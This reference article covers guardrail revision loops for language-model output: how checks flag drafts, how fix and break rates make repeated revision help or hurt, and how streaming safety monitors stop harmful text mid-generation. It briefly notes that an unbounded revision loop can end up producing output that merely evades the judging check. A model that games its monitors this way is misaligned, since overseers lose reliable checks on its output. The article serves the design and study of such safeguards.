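# Revising flagged language-model outputs before delivery, and the risks of repeated self-correction

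## How a flagged output is sent back and revised

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token depends on the request and on everything the model has written so far, and in ordinary generation the model never goes back to change earlier tokens. Companies that build chatbots, customer-service assistants and coding tools on such models often add software that checks the model's text for faults. The simplest systems reject a faulty text. Others return it to a model with a description of what is wrong, ask for a rewrite and check that too, sometimes several times before the user reads anything. Developers call this practice self-correction, refinement, remediation or re-asking, depending on the product and on what does the checking.

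A rewrite can remove the fault and keep the sound part of the draft, but it can also leave the fault in place or damage a sound sentence. Every attempt takes time and money. Whether another attempt is better than delivering the draft, blocking it or starting again depends on how often each of these outcomes occurs.

It was once unclear whether models could follow this kind of correction. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could delete up to three named offensive words from a sentence, and only the largest, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time. Self-Refine, in which one model drafts, criticises and rewrites, followed in 2023. By 2024, *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, by Pan, Saxon and colleagues, surveyed a family of methods built on automated feedback.

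### Streaming and buffering

A system can stream a text, showing each token as the model produces it, or buffer it, holding the text back until the checks have finished. Streaming avoids a long wait, but the user may see text that the checks would have stopped. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* puts the wait for a full response at several seconds, or longer when an application calls several models. In OpenAI's guardrails software, according to the documentation page *Streaming vs Blocking*, every check finishes by default before any output appears. With streaming switched on, the output checks run while the text is displayed, so a violation may appear briefly before a check stops it.

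The basic loop revises whole drafts and therefore requires buffering, since a bank cannot remove an account number from a message the customer has already read. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Rollback Problem* (2026) describes a compromise in which text is released in chunks, each after its own check, and gives 200 tokens as the default chunk size in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails software. A check can also run while the model is still writing, which *From Judgment to Interference* calls partial detection. Some methods then discard the latest stretch of text and generate again from an earlier point (backtracking).

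### The alternatives to revision

A flag is a check's verdict that a draft, or part of one, breaks a requirement. Once a system has a flag, it can do several things with the draft:

- Block it, and give the user nothing or a fixed message.
- Delete or mask the faulty part and deliver the rest. In an example from the documentation of Guardrails AI, a company whose software wraps checks around model calls, "damn you!" becomes "you!".
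- Retry from scratch: throw the draft away, send the same request again and rely on chance to produce something better.
- Revise with feedback: give a model the draft and an account of the fault, and ask for a corrected version.
- Hand the request over to another model or to a person.

Products differ in which of these options they offer. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* covers blocking and masking. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* covers nearly all of them, including logging the failure and delivering the draft anyway. It also notes that asking the model again does not work with streaming.

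A retry from scratch uses only the request, and deletion needs no model. A reviser (the model that rewrites the flagged draft, whether or not it wrote the draft) works from the request, the faulty draft and a description of the fault. The description gives it information that the first attempt lacked, but the reviser also tends to stay close to the faulty draft. The developer site Understanding Data cites the extra information in calling revision strictly better than regenerating, which seems too strong given this drawback. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes revision as local repair of one solution where other methods search among many, and warns that a wrong assumption can survive several rounds while the wording around it improves. Revision is a good choice for a draft with one bad sentence but may not be for one that rests on a misreading of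 the question.

Some systems handle a flagged draft according to how severe the violation is. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about a university's academic policies. The assistant checks each finished draft, automatically corrects minor violations, and rejects the draft outright for major ones.

### Checks and their two kinds of error

A check can be a rule in ordinary code, such as a pattern that matches card numbers, or a test suite that runs a generated program. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes three more elaborate kinds. A model provider may offer a moderation service that returns a risk score, which the system compares with a threshold. A developer can run a classifier, a smaller model trained for moderation, which works in much the same way. A second language model can also act as a judge, reading the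 draft together with written instructions and accepting or rejecting it. Judges can handle subtler requirements and give reasons, but they typically run five to ten times slower than classifiers.

Every check misses some faulty drafts and flags some sound ones. Recall is the share of faulty drafts that the check flags, and specificity is the share of sound drafts that it doesn't flag. Kuamr and colleagues instead use the probability that harmful text gets through (one minus recall) and the false positive rate (one minus specificity). When a check compares a score with a threshold, a stricter threshold raises recall and lowers specificity. Neither figure is reliably high in practice. Kuamr and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of language models as moderators in which recall fell as low as 43.1%.

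Missed faults and false alarms both matter more in a loop than in a simple filter. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and that a check has 90% recall and 95% specificity (invented figures, though not pessimistic ones). The check flags 36 of the faulty drafts and misses 4. It also flags 48 of the 960 sound drafts, so more than half of the 84 drafts sent to the reviser had nothing wrong with them. A reviser told to repair a sound draft will probably change something, and may break it. The 4 missed drafts never enter the loop. And because the same check judges the rewrite, any kind of fault it cannot detect will remain after any number of passes.

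### The loop step by step

In outline, the loop looks like this:

```
draft  = generate(request)
flags  = run_every_check(draft)
passes = 0

while flags is not empty and passes < limit:
    places   = locate(flags, draft)
    feedback = describe(flags, places)
    draft    = revise(request, draft, feedback)
    flags    = run_every_check(draft)
    passes   = passes + 1

if flags is empty:  deliver(draft)
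else:               fall_back(request, flags)
```

A pass is one round of feedback, rewriting and rechecking, so a draft that satisfies every check the first time takes zero passes.

*LLM with Guardrails*, a template from the open-source workflow engine Conductor, is a small but complete version of the loop. One model (GPT-4o) answers the user's request under a written policy. A cheaper one (GPT-4o mini) then checks the draft against the policy and returns a verdict, a list of violations and a repair instruction that must state specifically what to change. A fuller system would also locate each violation by linking it to a sentence, a data field or a failed test. The judge receives the draft and the policy but never the user's request, because a hostile request could contain text meant to steer the judge.

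GPT-4o then rewrites the draft, using a prompt that tells it to apply the instruction exactly and change nothing else. In Conductor's version, the reviser does not receive the request either. This presumably also protects it from hostile text, but it means the reviser can't identify which parts of the draft the user needed. The judge then checks the rewrite, and the workflow delivers it if it passes. If it fails, the workflow returns a machine-readable error instead of an answer, and the calling application has to supply a fallback for the user to read. When the rewrite passes, the workflow's output holds the original and repaired answers in separate fields, so an application that reads the wrong field will show the user the flagged draft.

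The loop has converged when a draft passes the checks within the permitted number of revision passes. The draft may still be faulty, because the checks can miss faults (their recall is imperfect). Two quantities describe how a revision pass changes the drafts themselves. The fix rate is the share of faulty drafts that one pass makes sound, and the break rate is the share of sound drafts that one pass makes faulty.

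### What can change within one request

A fixed loop sends the same kind of message to the same model each time, while an adaptive loop changes something based on what the last check found. There are four obvious things to change.

The best-supported influence on revision is probably how detailed the feedback is. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes models that translate English requirements into a formal language for statements about timing. Across four models, accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 percentage points higher when the feedback described the specific error than when it only told the model to try again, and two small models gained the most. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, tested feedback on tasks that demand specialised knowledge and have many separate requirements. Revisers repaired 34.4% of the requirements that the first attempt had failed when they learned only that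 it had failed, 36.8% when a critic wrote comments without the grading criteria, and 73.8% when the critic had the criteria. Detailed comments therefore added almost nothing on these tasks unless the critic knew the criteria. The same criteria also decided success, so the 73.8% figure overstates the benefit to expect when nobody has written down the real requirements. The effect of detail also depends on the reviser. On coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made good use of feedback that said only that the code had failed, which Yen and colleagues attribute to its ability to work out why.

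Detailed feedback can also be wrong. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 138 revisions of code that draws figures. The feedback that misled revisers either described the picture incorrectly, or described it correctly but was too vague to act on or didn't indicate how to repair the code.

Loops also differ in how much they rewrite, from a single number to the whole text. Understanding Data recommends telling the reviser to fix only the named error, arguing that a wholesale rewrite tends to break something that was fine. Because the reviser may not follow that instruction, a system can also enforce the limit in code, as *Ask Before You Answer* (2026) describes. Its system accepts a rewrite only if the text is complete, keeps at least half of the draft's length and 30% of its numbers (unless the repair was supposed to alter the length), and adds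 no year from outside the conversation. The rewrite must also meet every word limit, count, required phrase and exclusion that the draft met. Otherwise the system keeps the draft.

The choice of reviser can matter more than the choice of drafter. *RAIL Guard* (Verma, Prasun and Kumar, 2026) compares returning the evaluation to the original model with giving the draft to a separate model tuned for safety. The clearest evidence that revisers differ comes from *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which several models revised identical drafts using exact feedback on word count and missing phrases. Given 240 drafts written by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama corrected 76.2% within eight revisions, while GLM-4 9B, a model of similar size, corrected 12.9%. On drafts written by GLM, Llama corrected 85.4% and GLM corrected 8.3%. Hitting an exact word count is a narrow skill and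 these are small models, but a system that automatically returns a draft to the model that wrote it may be using the worse reviser.

The sources set different limits on the number of revision passes. Conductor permits one. Understanding Data suggests two after the first draft, for three attempts in all. *Crafter* (2026), which describes a system that generates scientific figures, allows up to three rounds and goes back to the best version so far whenever a round makes things worse. None of the three bases its limit on a measurement. Conductor's reason for having a limit at all is that an unbounded loop eventually produces something that merely evades the judge.

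This adaptation lasts for only one request. The next request starts with the original prompt and checks, and the model's weights have not changed. Separately, developers can use the record of past failures to change the prompts or checks between requests. Understanding Data advises that if one data field fails repeatedly across many requests, the fault lies in the prompt or the required format. If a check fails because the system retrieved no relevant documents, rewriting will not help. In such cases, further passes only hide a problem that should be fixed at its source.

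### A worked example: the account number and the fee

A customer asks her bank's assistant whether her account has a monthly fee. The bank runs two checks on the reply. A pattern rule flags any eight-digit number, since account numbers have eight digits. A language-model judge with access to the price list flags any mention of a fee that leaves out its conditions.

| Draft | Text | Account-number check | Fee check |
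|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Account 30418827 has a monthly fee of £5. There is no fee in any month when you pay in £1500 or more. | flag | pass |
| After pass 1 | Your account has a monthly fee of £5. | pass | flag |
| After pass 2 | Your account has a monthly fee of £5. There is no fee in any month when you pay in £1500 or more. | pass | pass |

In the first pass, the feedback is to remove the account number. The reviser does so, but also condenses the reply into one sentence and drops the condition. If the system reran only the failed check, it would find no account number and deliver this version, and a customer who pays in £2,000 a month would believe she owes £5. Because the bank reruns both checks, the fee check flags the rewrite, the second pass restores the condition, and the system delivers a reply that passes both checks.

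Jiang and colleagues write this requirement as a product. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the checks, each equal to 1 when a draft y satisfies it and 0 when it does not, then the draft succeeds only if

J(y) = c₁(y) × c₂(y) × … × cₙ(y) = 1,

with every check applied to the same draft. In the bank's case each check has passed at some point by the end of the first pass, but no single draft has passed both.

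Revisions that fix one problem and cause another are common enough to plan for. Yen and colleagues found that, of 842 revisions, 186 (22%) satisfied none of the feedback, 289 (34%) satisfied some of it and 367 (44%) satisfied all of it. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the revisions, using a prompt developed from 14 examples found by hand. Many of the revisions that satisfied all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the earlier draft had met. This happened mostly on tasks with many separate requirements and less often in coding. Verma and colleagues examined 169 drafts that their self-repair loop failed to bring up to standard and found that revision had made 21 of them worse. Large models can have this problem too. *ConWriter* (2026), which describes a system that writes long stories, reports that GPT-5 under repeated correction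 sometimes fixed the flagged inconsistencies but then missed the required length.

The guard from *Ask Before You Answer* would have rejected the bank's one-sentence rewrite because it is less than half as long as the first draft. But it would then have kept the first draft, which contains the account number. Returning to the earlier text makes sense when the fault is poor quality, but if that text discloses private information, the system has to block it or try again.

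### The order of the checks

Many systems run their checks in sequence and stop at the first failure. The documentation of NVIDIA's guardrails software describes this behaviour, and Talk Box, a toolkit for building chatbots, works the same way. If the bank's account-number rule runs first and ends the sequence, the fee check never runs on the first draft. The feedback then cannot include a note that the fee condition is correct and must stay, and that note would have prevented the damage. If a draft has two faults, the reviser also receives them one at a time and needs at least two passes.

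Running every check costs more per draft. For inputs, Conductor reduces this cost by running the free pattern rule before the paid model calls, so a message containing a card number never reaches a model. This works well when a failed check blocks the message. If the failure leads to a revision instead, the full list of faults is usually worth the extra calls, though that depends on what the judge costs relative to a rewrite.

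Order also matters when a check alters the text. In Talk Box, each check receives the text as the previous one left it, and the documentation recommends stripping personal data first so that a later keyword search does not match on an e-mail domain. The guardrails documentation from Pydantic, a maker of developer tools, recommends redacting a user's message last if the developer cares about the conversation history, because the redacted version never replaces the original there if a later check blocks the message. The earlier checks then work on the unredacted text. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns that input checks which alter text can produce wrong results when they run at the same time, and advises running them in sequence. For the bank, redacting first would keep the account number away from a judge that an outside company may operate. Redacting last would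 change the text after the fee check had passed it, so if the redactor deleted the whole sentence, including the fee condition, the reply would still go out as passed. Whatever the order, the system should deliver the same text that the checks inspected.

### When two checks send a draft back and forth

Suppose the bank now widens its privacy rule to flag any run of four or more digits, because a customer complained about a partial account number. The final reply in the table fails because "£1500" contains four digits in a row. Following feedback to remove the number, the reviser writes that there is no fee if she pays in enough each month. The fee check then flags the reply for leaving out the amount. The reviser restores it, and the privacy rule flags the reply again. The draft will alternate between these two failures until the passes run out, even though each rewrite follows the latest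 feedback.

Both requirements can be met here by writing "£1,500" with a comma, since the rule only looks for unbroken runs of digits. A reviser given both requirements might find this solution quickly. The bank should still fix the rule, because an account number written as 304-188-27 would also pass. Some conflicts cannot be resolved by rewording. If one check requires the full account number and another forbids it, only a person can decide which takes priority.

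Eshghie (2025), in *Repairing Language Model Pipelines by Meta Self-Refining Competing Constraints at Runtime*, reports a real case in which a model had to summarise a technical paragraph in a tweet of fewer than 100 characters that contained the words "GAN", "generator" and "discriminator". The first attempt was too long, the second lost a keyword and the third was too long again. When Eshghie's system detects this alternating pattern, it collects the failed attempts and all the active requirements and asks a model for one instruction that covers both competing requirements. In this case, the next attempt passed. This is a single demonstration with one small model, and it gives no success rate. Detection also took three failed drafts, and a loop that lists every requirement in every feedback message might avoid the problem with less computation. Eshghie also proposes saving such episodes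 as examples for developers to use when optimising prompts, which would help the system handle later requests.

Feedback can contradict itself even when the checks don't conflict. *Crafter* describes revision instructions that accumulate over several rounds, such as one to enlarge the title followed by one to reduce white space. The generator reports no error, and the figure gets worse although no single round looks wrong. Crafter therefore turns each diagnosis into an edit of one structured specification instead of letting instructions accumulate as free text.

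A stuck revision loop more often repeats the same draft than oscillates between different ones. Jiang and colleagues ran 19 models through up to eight revisions on three families of tasks and examined the runs that never succeeded. Between 49% and 71% of these, depending on the family, ended with three identical drafts in a row. Another 8 to 14% ended in a cycle through two or more drafts. They counted a cycle only when the texts matched exactly, which would miss a run like Eshghie's, where the faults alternate but the wording changes each time. Oscillation is therefore presumably more common than these figures suggest. In coding tests by Yen and colleagues, 48% of the revisions from Qwen3 Coder Flash were exact copies of the code that had just failed, while Sonnet 4.6 never submitted an exact copy. Detecting a stuck loop therefore requires checking for repeated text as well as alternating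 flags.

A revision loop that stops repeating itself may still fail to produce an output that passes every check. Jiang and colleagues studied runs on the word-count task that had begun to repeat themselves. They removed the earlier drafts and feedback from the reviser's context, keeping only the current draft and its list of faults. The share of runs that produced something new at the next step rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. The share that eventually satisfied every check rose by only 11 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5 points for GLM, to 8.3%.

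## What probability models predict about repeated passes

If the fix and break rates stay constant across passes, a short calculation gives the share of sound drafts after any number of passes and shows when another pass will lower it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured the two rates for a single pass in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) and extended the calculation to many passes in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025).

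### The fix-and-break recursion

The 2024 paper's Confidence Level, the chance that a correct answer survives revision, is one minus the break rate, B. Its Critique Score is the fix rate, F. Let A(t) be the share of drafts that are sound after t passes. The sound drafts after the next pass are the sound ones that survived plus the faulty ones that the reviser fixed:

A(t+1) = A(t)(1 − B) + (1 − A(t))F

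The share stops changing when breaks and fixes cancel out, so that A × B = (1 − A) × F. Solving for A gives the limit

L = F / (F + B).

Subtracting L from both sides of the recursion leaves A(t+1) − L = (1 − F − B)(A(t) − L). Each pass therefore multiplies the gap to the limit by 1 − F − B, and after t passes

A(t) = L + (1 − F − B)ᵗ (A(0) − L).

When F + B is less than 1, accuracy moves closer to L with each pass and never crosses it. L does not depend on the starting accuracy, so a system that starts above L becomes less accurate with every pass.

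Yang and colleagues' 2024 measurements include both gains and losses in accuracy. They tested eleven models on six datasets and prompted each revision by just asking the question again. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama 3 8B fixed 44.9% of its wrong answers and broke 8.3% of its right ones. Its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%, and the formula puts its limit at about 84%. GPT-4 Turbo fixed 23.9% of its wrong answers and broke only 3.2% of its right ones, but it started at 93.6%, above its limit of about 88%, and fell to 92.1%. It lost accuracy despite breaking a smaller share of its right answers than Llama did, because it had so few wrong answers to fix.

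Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the break-even condition as F > B × A/(1 − A), where F is the share of wrong drafts that revision fixes, B is the share of sound drafts it breaks, and A is the share of drafts that are sound to begin with. The multiplier A/(1 − A) is 3 when 75% of drafts are sound and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a pass with a break rate above 1/19 (about 5.3%) lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong draft. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect that matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

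For a single pass, all of this is arithmetic and holds exactly, but a developer has to record which drafts the revision fixed and which it broke, because accuracy before and after revision is not enough to work this out. Reitich shows that a published fall in GPT-4's score from 191 to 183 out of 200 is consistent with 8 breaks and no fixes, 17 breaks and 9 fixes, or anything in between.

The wording of the prompt can move the limit from above the starting accuracy to below it. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B "Are you sure?" and told it to reconsider, its fix rate on GSM8K rose by 3 points to 47.9%, but its break rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. That lowers the limit to about 68%, below the starting accuracy of 71.0%. In the 2025 paper, the same model's accuracy declines over several passes under this kind of prompt. Telling the model that its answer was probably right lowered both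 rates. Training did better than prompting. A version of Llama 2 7B trained both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones had a higher fix rate and a lower break rate than a version with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Tests over several passes

To test the recursion, Yang and colleagues estimated F, B and the starting accuracy from one pass, drew the curve these values implied, and compared it with five actual passes. They used eight models and eight datasets, including maths, coding, instruction following and common-sense questions, but ran only some of the 64 possible pairings because of the cost. They report that the curves align closely and that measured accuracy approaches the limit without exceeding it. They compare the curves visually and give no error figure, so it is hard to say how good the fit is.

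The more convincing test varied the starting accuracy. Llama 3 8B received prepared answers of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% were correct, and accuracy converged to the same value each time. Another test simulated a perfect check by never revising a correct answer. This makes B zero and the limit 100%, and the measured curve again followed the formula.

They conclude from these results that their theory "almost announces the death" of self-correction without outside evidence. That seems too strong, because their own formula gives Llama 3 8B a limit 13 points above its starting accuracy on GSM8K, and they tested no dedicated reasoning models.

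In *MarkovScale*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on five sets of maths problems. The predicted limits missed the measured accuracy by 2.88% on average. The misses were at most 0.1% on three sets and averaged about 7 points on the other two. The paper also describes calculating limits from the transitions observed during a run. If these predictions used the same runs they were tested on, some of the agreement is automatic, because fixes and breaks nearly balance over any long run. Wang and colleagues also tried to predict the rates of fixes and breaks separately for each question, but found the predictions too unstable and used averages for each dataset.

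Predictions based on average rates can become less accurate when the mix of tasks changes. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems again after reading another model's worked solution, estimated the rates on two samples and used them to predict the accuracy on a third. With the same mix of problems, the average prediction error was 0.8 percentage points. When he reweighted the third sample so that all the problems had the same number of nested operations, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level of nesting reduced it to 3.8 points. A bank that measures its rates on questions about fees should therefore measure them again before relying on them for questions about mortgages.

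### Do the rates stay constant?

The recursion also assumes that the second pass has the same fix and break rates as the first. Yang and colleagues checked this only for Llama 3 8B and found the rates nearly constant. Their set-up favours that result, since on each pass the model is given only its latest answer and the same question. An adaptive loop changes the feedback between passes, and extra material in the prompt can change the rates a lot. When Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28, compared with 100 when he added material written by another model to the prompt.

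The average fix rate can fall with each pass even if the reviser doesn't change, because the easier drafts get fixed first. Suppose that 50 of 100 faulty drafts have an 80% chance of being fixed on each pass and the other 50 have no chance. The first pass fixes 40 drafts, a fix rate of 40%. Only 10 of the remaining 60 are fixable, so the second pass fixes 8, compared with 24 if the rate had stayed at 40%.

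Several experiments show early gains that fade in this way:

- In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and then stopped improving. A constant 20% per round would have corrected about 49% after three rounds if none of the corrections were undone. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving and reached 68% and 61%. The paper suggests that stronger models make errors in setting up a problem, which are harder to repair than slips in calculation.
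- *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) ran up to five passes with several strategies and found almost no further information gain after the first revision.
- *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy usually levelled off after one or two passes. In open-ended answers the break rate also rose as revisions accumulated, while multiple-choice answers stayed stable.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) reports a pattern that no single pair of constant rates can produce. When each revision automatically replaced the previous answer, Qwen3-8B improved for two rounds and got slightly worse in the third. But these results are averaged over six benchmarks, and an average of steady curves, some rising quickly and others falling slowly, can have that shape. The recursion might therefore hold for each kind of task but not for the tasks combined.

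These results suggest that first-pass rates probably overstate how well later passes work, so a developer who wants to allow three passes should measure the rates for each one.

### Adding an imperfect check

In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the model reconsidered every answer. A loop with a separate check rewrites only the drafts that the check flags, so the rates depend on the check as well as the reviser. Let f be the chance that rewriting a flagged faulty draft fixes it, and b the chance that rewriting a flagged sound draft breaks it. Then

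F = recall × f

B = (1 − specificity) × b.

If a check has recall 0.68 and specificity 0.67, and a reviser has f = 0.4 and b = 0.3, then F is 0.68 × 0.4 = 0.272, B is 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.099, and the limit is 0.272/0.371, or about 73%. Each pass leaves about 63% of the gap to that limit. The inputs are assumptions, and the results are this reference's own arithmetic. The check is not unusually bad, though, since *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that most models judged their own answers correctly 60 to 80% of the time.

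| Passes | Sound drafts, starting at 50% | Sound drafts, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 59% | 84% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% |
| 3 | 68% | 77% |
| 5 | 71% | 75% |
| Limit | 73% | 73% |

The same check and reviser help the weaker system and harm the stronger one. When most drafts are already sound, false alarms matter more than missed faults. For the stronger system, perfect recall would raise the limit only to 80%, and every pass would still do harm. Raising specificity from 67% to 90%, with recall unchanged, would raise the limit to about 90%, the break-even point.

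The table assumes that every pass checks every draft, even those that have already passed. Most production loops instead deliver a draft as soon as it passes, as outlined in the previous section. The first pass gives the same result either way, but later passes can neither damage the sound drafts already delivered nor repair the faulty ones. With the same four inputs and no limit on passes, a loop that starts with 50% of drafts sound would end with about 68%, and one that starts with 90% would end with about 88%, slightly worse than with no loop at all. The second system loses 6 points in the first pass and then recovers 4, because the drafts still in the loop include a much higher proportion of faulty ones.

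### Retrying until something passes

Retrying from scratch can't introduce errors into a sound draft by rewriting it, but each new attempt adds another chance that a faulty draft will pass the check.

Suppose that half of all drafts are faulty, and that the check misses 10% of the faulty ones and flags 5% of the sound ones. (These figures are also assumptions, and the arithmetic is this reference's own.) Out of 100 requests, a system that checks each draft once and blocks the flagged ones delivers 47.5 sound replies and 5 faulty ones, and blocks the remaining 47.5. If the system instead retries each blocked request until a draft passes, and each attempt is independent of the last, every request ends in a delivery. The proportion of faulty replies among deliveries stays the same, so the system delivers about 90.5 sound replies and 9.5 faulty ones. Retrying therefore nearly doubles the number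 of faulty replies that users receive, even though the check is as accurate as before.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a is the chance that an attempt is both sound and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of delivering a sound reply within N attempts is

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The ratio a/s is the check's precision, the share of accepted drafts that are sound, and the system's success rate cannot exceed it, however many attempts are made. In the example, a is 0.475 and s is 0.525, which gives 90.5%. Iyengar derives the formula for a system that generates N candidates and picks at random among the accepted ones. Stopping at the first accepted draft gives the same result when the attempts are independent.

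In the example, retries add 9.5 sound replies for each additional faulty one. If a blocked request counts as neither good nor harmful, retrying is better unless a faulty reply does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a sound reply does good. A vague answer about opening hours probably falls below that threshold, while revealing another customer's account number is well above it.

### When attempts fail together

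Attempts at the same request are rarely independent. Some requests are easy and almost any draft will do, while others defeat the model nearly every time. Take the extreme case in which half of requests always produce sound drafts and the other half always produce faulty ones. Half of all drafts are still faulty and the check is the same, but retrying now has a very different effect:

| Share of requests that receive faulty text | One attempt | Up to three attempts | Unlimited attempts |
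|---|---|---|---|
| Every attempt independent | 5% | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| Half of requests always fail | 5% | 13.6% | 50% |

In the second row, retries for the hopeless requests can only produce faulty drafts, and the check eventually lets one through.

Real tasks fall between these extremes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers per maths problem and found that success rates differed widely between problems. According to Iyengar, Llama 3 8B solves an average problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The model's measured success rates imply only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

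In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), models solved the easy coding tasks within a few attempts, and on the harder tasks that remained, a program that passed the tests was more likely to be wrong. With a penalty for each faulty program accepted, the benefit of further attempts soon shrank and then became negative. Limiting the number of retries avoids the worst of this, and an output that passes after two failed attempts deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first.

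Adding judges may not help, because judges also make mistakes on the same answers. On MATH-500, a subset of the same problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight language-model judges whose verdicts Iyengar analysed. He proves that a majority vote lowers the best precision a system can reach whenever it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. The judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

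Revision attempts are probably even less independent than retries, since each one starts from the last draft. Jiang and colleagues found that, among runs that had not succeeded after four revisions, those that had repeated themselves more had lower odds of recovering in the next four, even after adjustment for the remaining errors and earlier progress. Two drafts with the same faults can therefore have different chances of recovering because of how the loop reached them, and the fix-and-break recursion does not account for this.

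### Drafts that are partly right

The recursion classes every draft as either sound or faulty, which Wang and colleagues describe as a deliberate simplification. The two-way split suits a maths problem with one answer much better than a reply that has to meet several requirements. In the bank example, the first two drafts both count as faulty, so the recursion records no change, even though the first pass removed the account number, the more serious problem, and left the reviser with a different problem to fix.

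Grouping outputs this way can also hide the reason for a failure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot show whether a model is sticking to a wrong answer or the question is too hard for it. Better feedback might help in the first case but probably not in the second.

Reitich tested how much information is lost by sorting answers only into right and wrong when different steps follow one another. Mistral solved a problem, solved it again after reading a solution by Llama 3.2, and passed the result to Qwen 2.5 to verify and fix. Reitich separately measured how often each of the last two steps fixed wrong answers and broke right ones, combined these rates to predict the final accuracy, and compared the prediction with the accuracy on a new sample. For pairs of linear equations, the prediction was off by 12 percentage points with the same rates for every type of problem,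 and by 1.7 points with rates for that type alone. Knowing whether an answer is right therefore seems to be enough for a rough forecast within one type of problem, though the prediction for the most deeply nested arithmetic was off by 6 points even with separate rates.

A developer could add more groups, such as "reveals private data" and "incomplete but harmless", and measure how often a pass moves drafts between them. The calculation would work the same way, and the developer could give each kind of fault a different weight. However, this would require more labelled data. A system that is right 95% of the time produces only 50 faulty drafts per 1,000, and splitting those among several kinds of fault leaves very few to estimate each rate.

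## Experiments on catching and rewriting text during generation

The calculations above assume a check that reads finished drafts. A check that runs while the model is still writing may catch a fault before the user sees it and before later sentences build on it, but it has to judge unfinished text. Researchers have mostly studied catching and rewriting separately. Monitors read the text as it is written and stop generation when they find a fault. In backtracking methods, the writing model itself learns to detect its faults and go back.

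### Monitoring tokens and sentences

The simplest monitor is a classifier trained on complete replies and rerun after every new token. *From Judgment to Interference* tested this with a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The classifier left 93% of benign replies unflagged when run on the complete text, but only 63% when run after every token. Unfinished sentences were unlike its training data, and each additional check was another chance for a false alarm.

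The paper proposes the Streaming Content Monitor, which learns from labels on individual tokens. The researchers assembled 29,000 prompt-reply pairs and had a language model label each sentence. A rule then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. The rule is crude, because a harmless noun receives the same label as the dangerous instruction around it, but the researchers had tried two other methods and judged the results worse.

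During training, the monitor also scores the reply as a whole, and a penalty ties the two kinds of score together. If h is the score for the whole reply and m is the highest score of any token in it, both between 0 and 1, the penalty is

−log(1 − h + h × m).

This penalty is zero when h is 0, and it grows very large when the monitor labels a reply harmful without finding a harmful token in it. It is meant to make the monitor use knowledge of how replies turn out when it judges each token. The penalty raised the share of harmful replies that the 7B monitor caught from 92.4% to 97.2%, but it also raised the share of benign replies wrongly flagged from 0.7% to 2.3%.

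The monitor stops a reply once it has flagged k tokens, and the developer chooses k. As k increased in the experiments, the share of stopped replies that were harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful replies that the monitor stopped (recall) fell from about 99% to 91%. A children's service would presumably want a lower k than a customer-service assistant would.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks text one sentence at a time, because a single token carries little meaning. The model writes into a hidden buffer. When it finishes a sentence, the guard reads the user's request and the whole reply so far, while the model writes the next one. If the guard accepts the text, the sentence appears on the user's screen. The user therefore sees only checked text and reads about one sentence behind the model.

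The guard is a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 62,000 full and partial conversations. Many of the partial ones end close to the first unsafe sentence, so the training data includes many examples from just before and just after a reply turns harmful. A version trained only on complete replies caught 61% of the unsafe replies in WildGuardTest, a public test set, within two sentences. Adding the partial conversations raised this to 89%.

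In simulations with recorded replies, the guard took 36 milliseconds to check each sentence and usually finished before the model had written the next one, so the checks added only about 36 milliseconds in total. Pausing the model during every check would have added 576 milliseconds.

### Forecasting where a reply is heading

Both of these monitors look for harm in the text so far. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a monitor called StreamGuard to estimate how harmful the rest is likely to be. For each unfinished reply in the training data, four language models wrote four continuations each. An existing safety classifier scored the 16 completed replies between 0 and 1, and the average became the value that StreamGuard learned to predict:

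risk(prefix) = (1/16) × Σ harm(prefix + continuation i).

The words "To build a bomb, first you must" contain no instructions, but their risk is high because most continuations would. The word "The" has a low risk even at the start of a reply that turned out to be harmful. Judging risk by likely continuations also means that nobody has to mark the exact token at which each training reply became unsafe, which is expensive and somewhat arbitrary.

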